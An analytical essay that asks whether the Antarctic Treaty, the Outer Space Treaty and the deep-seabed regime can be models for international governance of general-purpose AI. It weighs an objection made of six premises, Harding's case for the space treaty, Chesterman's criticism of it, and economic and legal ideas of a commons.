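# Whether treaties for Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed can serve as models for governing general-purpose AI

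## Three treaties for places, and the objection to copying them for AI

Three treaties set rules for places where no state has generally recognised sovereignty. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 covers Antarctica and the seas around it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers space, the Moon and the planets. Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea covers the deep ocean floor. Lawyers call such areas, which lie outside any state's jurisdiction, global commons. All three agreements are place-based treaties, meaning that their rules apply because an activity happens in a defined area. For example, the Antarctic Treaty prohibits a missile test at the South Pole but not in Nevada.

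Some writers have proposed these treaties as models for governing artificial intelligence internationally. Verity Harding, formerly of the AI company DeepMind, makes that case for the Outer Space Treaty. Part of the appeal is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Antarctic and space treaties during the Cold War, and both treaties are still in force. Critics answer that AI is a technology, and that rules written for a place depend on features that technologies lack.

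### Antarctica

Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) in Washington on 1 December, and it came into force in June 1961, once all twelve had ratified it. They had just taken part in the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957–58, and the preamble presents the treaty as a way to continue that cooperation. The treaty applies south of 60 degrees South, including the ice shelves, but states keep their ordinary high-seas rights in the ocean there.

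Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. States may not build military bases or fortifications there, hold manoeuvres or test any weapons. Article V also bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. A government can still send military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose if it tells the other parties in advance, so an air force plane may carry scientists there.

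Territory was the harder problem because seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlap. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves the dispute unresolved. No party gives up a claim by joining, and none has to recognise anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Antarctica therefore works as a commons because governments agreed to treat it as one, even though the old claims remain.

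Any member of the United Nations may join the Antarctic Treaty, but only the Consultative Parties take part in decisions. The twelve founders have this status by right. A state that joins later has it only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by carrying out substantial research there, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Consultative Parties may also send inspectors anywhere on the continent. Their measures take effect only when all of them approve, so each one has a veto. Twenty-nine Consultative Parties and fifteen others attended the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

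The Antarctic Treaty has few institutions for a regime that covers a tenth of the Earth's surface. It had no permanent office until 2004, when the parties set up a small Secretariat in Buenos Aires. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* says the Secretariat supports the annual meetings and passes information between states. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents. The regime has nonetheless grown a good deal. The original text has no rule on mining, but in 1991 the parties agreed a protocol on environmental protection that prohibits all activities related to mineral resources.

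### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty borrowed some of its provisions from the Antarctic Treaty. It draws mainly on a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States opened it for signature in January 1967, and it came into force that October.

The Outer Space Treaty applies to outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, but does not define the altitude at which outer space begins. All states are free to explore and use this area, but Article II bars them from appropriating any part of it by declaring sovereignty, occupying it or using it. This ban was agreed before anyone had landed on the Moon, whereas the Antarctic Treaty suspended claims that states had already made.

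The Outer Space Treaty bans states from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space. Stricter rules, similar to Antarctica's, apply only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, which must be used exclusively for peaceful purposes, without military bases, weapons tests or military manoeuvres. The treaty doesn't prohibit spy satellites in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that it also doesn't prohibit nuclear missiles from crossing space on their way to a target, and that it leaves "weapons of mass destruction" undefined.

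Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, companies may operate in space, but each state is internationally responsible for its national activities there, including those of "non-governmental entities", which it must authorise and continuously supervise. Article VII makes a state liable for damage to other parties to the treaty from an object that it launches, or that someone launches from its territory or facility. The treaty therefore does mention private actors, although Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space* that it does not, and some historians attribute the supposed omission to a belief that private actors would never reach space. However, the treaty has no rules on what a company may own or sell.

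The treaty has no secretariat, no inspectors for orbit and no regular meeting of its parties. Sandler's paper argues for creating such a meeting. More than a hundred states sit on the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which produced guidelines on long-term sustainability in 2019. The guidelines are voluntary, and officials from several national space agencies told Sandler that they follow them when the benefits outweigh the costs.

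No forum exists to settle whether the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation rules out mining the Moon. States tried to settle the question with the Moon Agreement of 1979, but few ratified it, none of them a spacefaring power. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg followed in 2017. Both hold that their laws are compatible with the ban, but some other states and legal scholars disagree.

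### The deep seabed

The deep seabed regime grants rights as well as restraining states. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's delegate, told the UN General Assembly that the ocean floor held vast mineral wealth and that a scramble for it would enrich a few developed states and end in war. *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining* (Pecoraro and Shah, 2026) traces the regime from that speech through a 1970 General Assembly declaration to the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took more than fourteen years of work, according to the United Nations.

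The Convention calls the seabed and subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction "the Area". The Area begins where the claims of coastal states stop and has no coordinates of its own. Its edge is unsettled in many places because more than fifty submissions from states seeking a continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles still await a decision.

Under the Convention's *Principles Governing the Area*, the Area and its resources are "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim sovereignty over any part of it, and no state, company or person may appropriate any part. All rights in the minerals belong to humankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, acts on its behalf. The Authority must provide for equitable sharing of the financial benefits, adopt rules to protect the marine environment and promote the transfer of mining technology to developing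 countries. The Area, too, is open for peaceful purposes only.

Anyone who wants to mine the seabed needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and a company also needs a state party to sponsor it. The sponsor must make sure that the company follows the rules, but it is not liable for the company's violations if it took all necessary and appropriate measures. The Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of January 2026. Some holders are governments, such as India and South Korea. Others are companies, such as Global Sea Mineral Resources, sponsored by Belgium, and Nauru Ocean Resources, sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru. Seven of the contracts cover areas that the Authority reserves for developing countries. Contractors review their work with the Authority every five years and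 must give back parts of their areas over time.

These contracts permit only exploration. The Authority still has no rules for commercial mining, although in 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that required the Authority to finish them within two years. The Authority's 172 members ended their 2026 session without agreement, Swissinfo reported in *Tiefseebergbau*, and more than 45 states now want a moratorium.

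The regime has also never included all the states that matter to it. Industrialised countries rejected parts of the original scheme, and a 1994 agreement was meant to bring them in by weakening the provisions that favoured developing countries. The United States still did not join. In January 2026 its ocean agency, NOAA, issued a rule claiming authority under a 1980 US law to license American companies to mine the Area, and a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that the application overlaps with areas where the same firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold contracts from the Authority.

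Sources differ on how far this has gone. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi 2026) says that the United States has begun to license commercial recovery. Two weeks later, Legal 500 reported that the application was still under review and that the company expected the process to finish by the first quarter of 2027. Pecoraro and Shah consider it an open question whether Part XI binds states that never joined. Mathlouthi argues that the duties to prevent pollution do bind those states, as customary law, however the question of title to the minerals is settled.

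### What a general-purpose AI model is

General-purpose AI means AI models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The best-known examples are the chatbots that became familiar after 2022. Each relies on a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable settings, called the model weights. Training produces these weights, and for most purposes they can be treated as the model itself.

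Training starts from random weights. The developer runs text through the function, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word and calculates, for each weight, which small change would have made that word more likely. Each weight *w* then becomes *w* − η·∂L/∂w, where *L* measures the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a model that can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires considerable knowledge about the world. In a second phase, the developer adjusts the weights again using examples of good answers and rewards for completing tasks, and the model also learns to refuse some requests.

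All this takes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. The computation in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is large, but well short of the largest. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would finish such a run in a million seconds, or about twelve days. In real runs, chips average perhaps a third to a half of their top speed, so it would take about a month. Few organisations own 10,000 such chips, and those that do keep them in large data centres with large power supplies.

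The finished model is tiny by comparison. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive.

Most of the strongest American models stay on servers that their developers control. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or close an account. Other models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People who download one can run it on their own hardware, retrain it for far less than it cost to train and strip out its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. A thief who copies the weights of an unpublished model can do much the same.

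In late 2026, firms build nearly all the leading models. The main American firms are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The main Chinese firms include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have published the weights of many of their models. Governments buy, regulate and sometimes fund AI, but they do not run its development as they ran the space programmes of the 1960s.

### The objection in six premises

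The objection to copying place-based treaties for AI, with each step made explicit, goes as follows.

1. AI is not a commons. Antarctica, space and the Area lie outside every state's jurisdiction, or states treat them as if they did. The data centres, staff and companies that produce AI are all inside some state and under its laws, so a treaty on AI would have to reach into national territory.
2. AI has no boundary. A ship's captain can tell when the ship crosses 60 degrees South. A model works wherever there is a copy of its weights and a computer able to run it.
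3. AI has no few access points. An access point is a place or step through which everyone must pass to take part in an activity. Reaching orbit takes a rocket and a launch site, and mining the Area takes ships and machines that few possess. Using an open-weight model takes a download.
4. The activity is not visible. Inspectors can walk into an Antarctic station, and other states can see a rocket go up. From outside, a data centre that is training a dangerous model looks like one that is doing something else.
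5. Nobody can tell the permitted uses from the forbidden ones. A military base on the ice differs visibly from a weather station, whereas the same model, with the same weights, can debug a hospital's software and look for ways to break into it.
6. Firms build AI. The states that signed in 1959 and 1967 were promising things about their own expeditions and their own rockets. A treaty on AI would have states promise things about private companies, with investors and commercial secrets to protect.

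The objection is that the three treaties hold because of features that AI lacks, and that an AI treaty modelled on them would fail.

Each premise holds only if AI lacks the feature in question and the treaties depend on that feature. Critics mostly argue the first point, which is often easier to show, but the treaty texts cast some doubt on the second. The space treaty has lasted since 1967 without defining where space begins, and companies hold many of the seabed contracts. The premises also differ in how much they would rule out. If no one can see the activity, verification, which means checking whether parties keep an agreement, becomes very hard under any treaty. If AI is merely not a commons, that rules out much less, because states have made many treaties about what happens on their own territory.

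The usual reply to the objection is that a treaty can govern compute instead of models, because advanced AI needs many specialised chips, which few companies can make and which sit in data centres that are hard to hide. On this view, rules that apply above a set amount of training computation, controls on the chips and inspections of the data centres would provide the boundary, access points and visibility that geography provides for the three treaties.

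Most published versions of the objection attack the comparison with nuclear weapons, and with it the idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. Critics have paid less attention to Antarctica, space and the seabed, so the six-premise version is a composite and not any one author's position. The premises about access points, visibility, uses and firms carry over from the nuclear debate with little change. The premises about commons and boundaries are specific to place-based treaties, since nuclear safeguards apply inside states and never relied on a commons.

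## What one treaty can lend to another field

Nobody proposes to copy the Antarctic Treaty clause by clause for AI. The six premises weaken the case for borrowing from a treaty to different degrees, depending on which part negotiators want to use.

The drafters of a new treaty could borrow a principle from an older one, such as the rule that no state may own the Moon. They could borrow the machinery for applying a principle, such as inspections, licences, a secretariat or a meeting where each member has a veto. Or they could borrow the timing, by reaching agreement before states and companies depend on the activity.

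The Outer Space Treaty consists almost entirely of principles, the seabed regime has the most institutions and procedures, and the Antarctic Treaty lies in between.

Most of the objection concerns the machinery of licensing and inspection. If AI has no boundary, officials cannot tell where their authority starts, and if it has no access points, they have nowhere to check a licence. Inspectors cannot inspect activity they cannot see, and if permitted and forbidden uses look alike, they cannot judge what they find. These are serious problems for anyone designing an inspectorate, but they don't show that governments couldn't agree on a principle or that they should wait. The premise that AI is not a commons is the only one that bears directly on a principle, the ban on ownership. The premise about firms bears partly on timing.

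However, rivals still need some reason to trust each other when they agree on a principle without machinery to enforce it. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, in a resolution with no provisions for verification. The history in the State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* explains that the United States supported it partly because American officials thought their own tracking systems could detect launches and devices in orbit. A government that could not check an AI agreement on its own might refuse even a one-sentence promise, so the premise about visibility also applies to agreements without verification machinery.

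### The case for the space treaty

Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, an essay for Cambridge University's Bennett Institute, bases the comparison between space and AI on politics rather than geography. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in the middle of the Cold War, about two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon, in a period Harding considers at least as dangerous as 2020. She sees the same conditions in AI: a scientific advance that may be very large, uncertainty about when and how it will come, and tension between great powers. The treaty shows that rivals in a similar position were able to agree on general principles, although many people who work on AI conclude that global agreement even on those is impossible.

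Harding also defends the treaty's brevity. It has seventeen articles, and she calls its limited nature "a feature and not a flaw", arguing that if negotiators had tried to predict every problem, they would have had nothing in place by the time of the Moon landing. A short treaty can still be specific. The news site Quartz, reporting on her essay, contrasted the treaty's flat prohibition of military bases on the Moon with the OECD's principle that AI should benefit people and the planet. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries.

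Later events partly support her view. States added agreements on rescuing astronauts in 1968, liability for damage in 1972 and registering space objects in 1976 (Guido, *How the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 Influenced the Outer Space Treaty*, Library of Congress). The short Outer Space Treaty did serve as a foundation for these agreements, although the Moon Agreement attracted few states and later attempts at space arms control failed.

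Harding concedes that the treaty will probably not last as a framework. Its drafters did not expect spaceflight to become so cheap or private companies to take part, and she lists satellite firms, debris and military plans such as the US Space Force among the problems that the treaty cannot help with. She slightly overstates the problem with companies, since Article VI makes each state responsible for its own companies. Debris is harder to deal with because it accumulates as more operators launch, and the treaty gave nobody the power to respond.

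Zia Khan, who heads the Rockefeller Foundation's work on technology, told Quartz that he expects any fixed set of rules to be wrong in places or to go out of date. He therefore wants governments to create a rule-making body as well as a first treaty. If he is right, starting with principles only postpones the difficulties with institutions. But the body can be small. The Antarctic parties banned mining three decades after their treaty came into force, through a meeting that still had no permanent staff.

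Harding extended the argument in a book, *AI Needs You* (Princeton University Press, 2024), which rejects the familiar comparison between AI and the atomic bomb and draws instead on the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her summary of the book, explains that she looks less at technical details, such as the two powers' relative satellite capabilities, than at political ones. This protects her argument from objections about chips and model weights. But the technical facts may have made the politics easier, as the American tracking systems did in 1963, and we cannot learn how much they helped by studying the politics alone.

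### How early the agreement came

The argument for reaching agreement early predates the Outer Space Treaty. In his *Address Before the 15th General Assembly of the United Nations*, Eisenhower (1960) asked governments to extend the Antarctic principle to space while no nation yet had vested interests there. "Barriers to agreement are now lower than they will ever be again," he said. He reminded them that the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, and warned that the chance to agree on space might be just as brief.

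The record only partly supports him. As early as 1957, the Soviet Union rejected a Western proposal for inspections in space, while it was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch its first satellite. From 1960 to 1962 it refused to restrict space to peaceful uses unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. It dropped that condition only in 1963, after the two countries had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. By then both had been launching satellites for years and had sent people into orbit, yet the barriers to agreement were lower than in 1960.

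The treaty also left alone most of what the two powers were already doing, including their spy satellites and long-range missiles. It mostly banned things that neither government had started. In 1963 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had said that his country had no intention of putting weapons of mass destruction in space.

So the lesson about timing is only that rivals find it easier to give up what they are not doing and do not plan to do. That weakens the comparison with AI, and did even when Harding first made it. Khan also told Quartz that algorithms, unlike rockets in the 1960s, were already everywhere in business. Since 2022 general-purpose models have become ordinary commercial products, and a treaty against building or selling them would be closer to a ban on satellites in 1967 than to the ban on lunar bases.

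Acting early could still help with particular uses of AI that no government relies on yet. Harding's chapter on space seems to be partly about this. According to a review of her book in the Morning Star, a British newspaper, the chapter compares the space treaty with efforts to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Those weapons are a much narrower target than general-purpose AI, and the 1967 negotiators chose a similarly narrow one.

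### Chesterman's criticism

The most detailed reply to Harding is *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review of her book and two others by Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore. He finds her examples "curious" ones for an argument that the public should help to steer AI. Private interests now drive space exploration, he writes, and Elon Musk, a leading figure in AI, dominates the American space programme.

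This is a fair criticism of the book's wider thesis about public participation, but it weakens the claim about the treaty less, because whether rivals can agree on a few prohibitions is a separate question from who runs the rockets. Companies now do much of the launching, yet no state has claimed a piece of the Moon, and the Morning Star review credits the treaty with keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit so far.

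Chesterman also objects to Harding's description of AI as a "blank sheet" for global norms, like space in the middle of the twentieth century. He answers that neither was ever blank, and the history of space law supports him. In 1961 the General Assembly commended to states the principles that international law applies in space and that no nation may appropriate it. A fuller declaration followed in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty made much of it binding. This history makes the treaty look less bold but strengthens the case for borrowing from it, because diplomats reached it in small steps, through non-binding texts that gave each side time to find out what the other would accept.

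His last point is the most damaging. In Harding's account, the treaty owes a great deal to Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, and her other examples also depend on similar figures. If agreement needs leaders of that kind, the treaty is inspiring but offers no method anyone can follow. Harding writes that the political will is now missing, and Chesterman, writing early in Donald Trump's second term, saw little hope that it would return.

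The negotiating history points to an explanation that depends less on individual leaders. The Soviet Union dropped its demand about foreign bases. In June 1966 the Americans submitted a draft that covered only celestial bodies, but they accepted the wider scope of the Soviet draft, which covered all of space. By September the two sides had settled most of the text. Leaders mattered, but so did overlapping interests, which diplomats can look for without waiting for a leader like Kennedy.

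Harding's choice of a success also creates a selection problem. Another book in Chesterman's review, by the historian Waqar Zaidi, covers campaigns from the preceding decades that failed to place aviation and atomic energy under international control. Some of the campaigners wanted an international air force. The UN Charter included a weaker version, in which members would make national forces available to the Security Council by special agreement, but no member has ever concluded such an agreement. States eventually accepted more modest oversight of civil aviation and nuclear energy.

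Chesterman expects the same resistance over AI. He sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, although he argued for an international AI agency himself in 2021. Harding is still right that hostile powers can agree on a few definite prohibitions concerning a new technology. But the space treaty does not show that they would hand control of the technology to an international body, and the plans for aviation and atomic energy suggest that they would not.

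### From Antarctica to space

Space law drew on the law of other fields, so it shows what can happen when negotiators carry a treaty into a new one. In a 1997 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist M. J. Peterson examined how diplomats used the high seas and Antarctica as analogies when they wrote space law. Documents from the period show that they borrowed selectively.

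In *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967), the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons call the Antarctic Treaty an "obvious precedent" and note that both the American and the Soviet drafts of 1966 contained provisions plainly based on it.

| Subject | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Military activity | No bases, manoeuvres or weapons tests anywhere in the treaty area | The same prohibitions, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies |
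| Sovereignty | Old claims frozen, no new ones | No claims at all |
| Science | Freedom of research; states share plans and results "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" | Freedom of research; states report on their activities, with the same qualifying phrase |
| Inspection | Consultative Parties may inspect any area at any time | States may visit facilities on celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice |
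| Decisions | Regular meetings, with a veto for each Consultative Party | No meeting of the parties |

The Outer Space Treaty took its principles on science and bases almost word for word from the Antarctic Treaty. Its rule on sovereignty is stricter, which was easier to agree because no country yet had a lunar claim to protect. Guido's account for the Library of Congress obscures this difference by stating that the Antarctic negotiators decided no country could claim sovereignty there.

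The Outer Space Treaty restricted military activity less than the Antarctic Treaty had, since the United States and the Soviet Union already had military uses for orbit, and it dropped most of the inspection system. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty*, issued when that treaty was signed, presented inspection as the assurance of peaceful use. A year later he wanted the UN to verify every space launch in advance. The Outer Space Treaty instead obliges states to consider requests from others to watch a launch, on terms agreed between them. It also provides for visits to stations on the Moon, but none has been built.

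The high seas were a second model for the Outer Space Treaty. Stevenson told a UN committee in December 1961 that freedom of space, "like freedom of the seas", would serve every nation. The treaty accordingly leaves space open to all, and a spacecraft stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it, much as a ship stays under the law of its flag. But the treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit, while nuclear-armed submarines may cruise the high seas. Apart from that ban, its rules for orbit resemble those for the oceans, while its rules for the Moon resemble those for Antarctica.

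Negotiators also rejected an available model for space. Before 1960, lawyers debated whether a state could acquire part of the Moon by discovery, occupation or annexation, as states had acquired land on Earth. The question became more concrete when a Soviet craft carrying the Soviet flag reportedly hit the Moon, although Moscow made no claim as a result. Dembling and Arons report that writers thought the old rules could apply but did not want them to. Diplomats rejected the closest legal precedent because they disliked its likely results, and they could choose among analogies for AI in the same way.

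### The lunar south pole, and back to Antarctica

Recent proposals for the Moon show that such borrowing is only partial, even between remote places that no state owns. The lunar south pole has water ice in craters that never get sunlight, and several countries and companies want it for drinking water, oxygen and fuel. In *Terrestrial Policy Frameworks Applied at the Lunar South Pole*, Paulson, a 2026 fellow of the lunar policy organisation Open Lunar, estimates that only about a dozen sites combine concentrated ice with practical access, and expects operators to outnumber those sites within a decade. Paulson tests four sets of rules from Earth against this problem.

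None of these agreements fully fits resource extraction on the Moon. The Antarctic parties prohibited mining before commercial pressure could build, whereas many lunar missions depend on extraction. The law of the sea gives states resource zones based on their coastlines, which have no equivalent on the Moon. Fishing agreements work partly because fish migrate and breed, so states can share a stock, but lunar ice stays in its crater and is not replenished. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite positions, registers users on a first-come, first-served basis. That is tolerable for frequencies, which the next user receives undamaged, but for ice it would reward whoever arrived first and leave later arrivals with nothing.

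Paulson too readily treats the seabed's mineral deposits as effectively inexhaustible. The metallic nodules that most seabed contractors seek are fixed in place and take millions of years to form. An authority that assigns plots and makes contractors return part of them has therefore already faced something like the lunar problem.

Paulson still sees some use in the models. A lunar regime could adopt the seabed regime's licensing system, Antarctica's sharing of scientific data, the fishing agreement's provisions for poorer states, and the telecommunication union's procedure for preventing neighbours from interfering with each other. Negotiators would still have to invent a way of tracking how much ice is left. Most of these are institutional mechanisms, so such mechanisms can be transferred to another field, though piecemeal and with alterations.

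Rules for space do not transfer well to Antarctica either. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for lunar exploration that the United States launched in 2020, allow signatories to extract resources. *The Moon’s Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* (2024), published in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, gives two main reasons why they would not work there. Any mining scheme in Antarctica would have to settle the old territorial claims, whereas nobody has a claim on the Moon. The Accords also began among like-minded countries, without Russia or China. Both have full decision-making powers in Antarctica, so other countries could not simply present them with a finished text.

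The Antarctic parties negotiated mining rules in the 1980s and concluded a minerals convention in 1988, but it failed after Australia and France declined to join. The Strategist attributes the collapse to the UN, where the General Assembly asked in 1986 for a halt to the talks until all states could take part. That request doesn't fully explain the failure, because the parties still concluded the convention two years later.

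If the rules for one icy, remote and ownerless place do not fit another, it is unsurprising that a clause of the Antarctic Treaty might not work for AI. Space lawyers faced the same difficulty and kept the parts they could use. This is a reason to reject the strong version of the objection, that a treaty for a place can offer nothing to a technology.

The borrowing between the Antarctic and space treaties doesn't show how much of them would be usable for AI. The rule against ownership passed easily from Antarctica to the Moon because no government was effectively in charge of either. AI has owners, and they live under governments. Cyberspace presented the same problem when some lawyers proposed in the 1990s to treat it as another international space. The rule against ownership, which moved most easily from Antarctica to the Moon, may therefore be the hardest to apply to AI. A narrow ban on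 a few uses, modelled on the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, does not depend on anyone giving up ownership.

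## Whether AI is a commons

The three treaties cover commons in the legal sense, places that no state governs. Economists use the word for a resource that can be used up and is hard to keep people from using. Something can be a commons in only one of these senses, so the premise that AI is not a commons has to be tested against both.

### The legal and economic meanings

The legal definition of a commons comes mostly from international organisations. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Franzese, 2009) quotes the one that UN and OECD bodies use: "natural assets outside national jurisdiction", such as the oceans, outer space and the Antarctic. Franzese, a US Air Force lawyer, thinks this definition leaves out what the three places have in common. A treaty governs each of them and lists permitted and prohibited uses. Each has boundaries, states have given up or suspended their claims to it, and no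 single state could control all of it.

General-purpose AI meets only the last of these conditions, and only loosely. No state controls all of AI, but the United States and China each control a large part of it, whereas no state controls a large part of the oceans or the Moon. States bring about most of the other conditions by agreement. Franzese's list therefore explains why AI is not a legal commons today, but not whether states could make it one.

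Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* that international lawyers also distinguish two kinds of ownerless place, one that a state could in principle acquire (*res nullius*) and one that no state can (*res communis*). Antarctica is the standard example of a *res nullius*, since only the Antarctic Treaty keeps states from claiming more of it. (Krishnamurthy writes that the treaty freezes claims until 2048, but Article IV has no end date.) The high seas and outer space are examples of *res communis*. Neither term fits a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, which is already under a state's sovereignty.

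Economists instead define a commons as a resource that people can deplete and from which it is hard to exclude them, such as a fishing ground, a pasture or groundwater. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that such resources tend towards ruin, because a herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain while all the herders share the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found many communities that had avoided this by making and enforcing their own rules.

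It is also hard to keep people from using a public good, such as street lighting, but their use doesn't deplete it. Public goods are usually undersupplied because people can benefit without paying. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, is easy to restrict to paying members, and one member's use leaves as much for the rest. A private good, such as a sandwich, is also easy to restrict, but one person's use leaves less for others. "Public good" is a technical term here and does not imply that the thing benefits the public, so a published recipe for a nerve agent counts as one.

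Economists call a resource a commons if it is hard to keep people from using it and each use leaves less for others. Lawyers use the word for areas and resources outside any state's territory. Fish on the high seas meet both definitions. A village pasture lies inside a state, so it meets only the economic definition. Most of outer space meets only the legal one, because a spacecraft that crosses it doesn't use it up.

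### Which parts of AI qualify

AI consists of several things that behave differently, so it has no single place in this scheme.

| Part of AI | Can someone keep others out? | Does use leave less for others? | Economic type | Outside every state's jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Yes | Yes | Private good | No |
| Weights that a developer keeps private | Yes, unless someone steals them | No | Club good | No |
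| Published weights | Hardly | No | Public good | No, every copy is on a computer somewhere |
| Safety from a serious accident | No | Arguably | Public good, with some features of a commons | The harm could cross borders, but the source is inside a state |

Chips are the simplest case. While one customer trains a model on a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and the owner decides who gets access. Chips are also the part of AI most firmly inside national territory. Even a data centre in orbit would stay under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it.

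A developer can give a million people access to the same private weights without depleting them, but each answer uses some chip time. Customers therefore buy a bundle of a club good (access to the weights) and a private good (the chip time). This matters for proposals to share AI with poorer countries, because a developer that shares its weights still has them, but someone has to supply the chips to run them.

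Publishing a model's weights turns it from a club good into something close to a public good. A licence may forbid some uses, and a government may ban downloads on its own territory, but nobody can reliably take copies back. Open-weight models are usually older or weaker than the best closed ones. Overuse cannot ruin published weights, so the usual economic argument for managing a commons doesn't apply.

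The strongest candidate for an economic commons is the safety that everyone shares. If a developer gains *b* from a risky project that has a probability *p* of causing an accident that costs the world *L*, the project is worthwhile for the world as a whole only if *b* > *pL*. But a developer that bears only a share *s* of the damage will go ahead whenever *b* > *spL*. In a hypothetical case, a project would earn its developer $1 billion and have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion, ten times the gain, but a developer that would bear 1% of the damage expects to lose only $100 million, so it goes ahead.

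An AI developer has the same incentive as Hardin's herder, because it keeps the gains from its project and shares the risk with everyone else. If people can tolerate only so much total risk, each project uses up some of that allowance, as each cow uses up some grass. The analogy is imperfect because herders can see how much grass is left, while nobody can measure the remaining margin of safety. The owner of a chemical plant beside a national border has the same incentive, but the plant is not usually called a commons. Although people share exposure to an accident, the activity that might cause it has an owner and falls under a government's jurisdiction.

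States already protect a shared resource, the ozone layer, by regulating industry within their own borders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories in each country may produce, and governments agreed to it without having to declare the factories common property.

### The case for making AI a commons

Almost no part of AI is now a commons in fact or in law; data centres, for example, have owners. But existing ownership does not refute the proposal that states should make AI a commons. The deep seabed became the common heritage of humankind only because states declared it so.

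Proposals to treat AI as a commons would do very different things. Wye and Su (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as A Common Heritage of Mankind*, want to treat the basic components of AI as an "intellectual common". They aim to free certain AI technologies from intellectual property rights so that more people can experiment with them and build useful applications, and discuss open-access and open-data licences as a way to do so.

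This proposal borrows the term "common heritage" from the seabed regime but reverses the regime's main rule. Miners need a contract to work in the Area, whereas Wye and Su want to remove permissions that people now need. Anyone worried about misuse would find this version of common heritage worse than the status quo. It might also widen access less than Wye and Su hope, because the companies with the strongest models protect them mainly by keeping the weights on their own servers. Changing patent or copyright law would not release those weights or supply chips.

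The standard argument against common ownership also applies differently to AI models than to minerals. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a report from a left-wing British think tank that wants to keep space in common, says that free-market think tanks cite Hardin to claim that common heritage would lead to waste and depletion of space resources. They also argue that entrepreneurs will not pay the enormous costs of private space ventures unless they can own what they find. The depletion argument fails for model weights, because copying doesn't use them up. The cost argument applies more readily, since training a leading model is very expensive and a developer recovers the money by charging for access. But it isn't conclusive, because several Chinese firms publish weights that they paid to produce.

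Other writers care less about access to the technology than about who gains from it. Shukla and Tarun (2025), in *Human Rights In The Age Of Algorithms*, an article for the Indian legal news site LiveLaw, observe that only countries and institutions with the resources to develop and deploy AI benefit much from it. They ask whether international law could treat AI as part of the global commons, although their subtitle calls it a "global public good". Economists would distinguish the two, and would say that a published model can be a public good while most of the profits go to a few firms.

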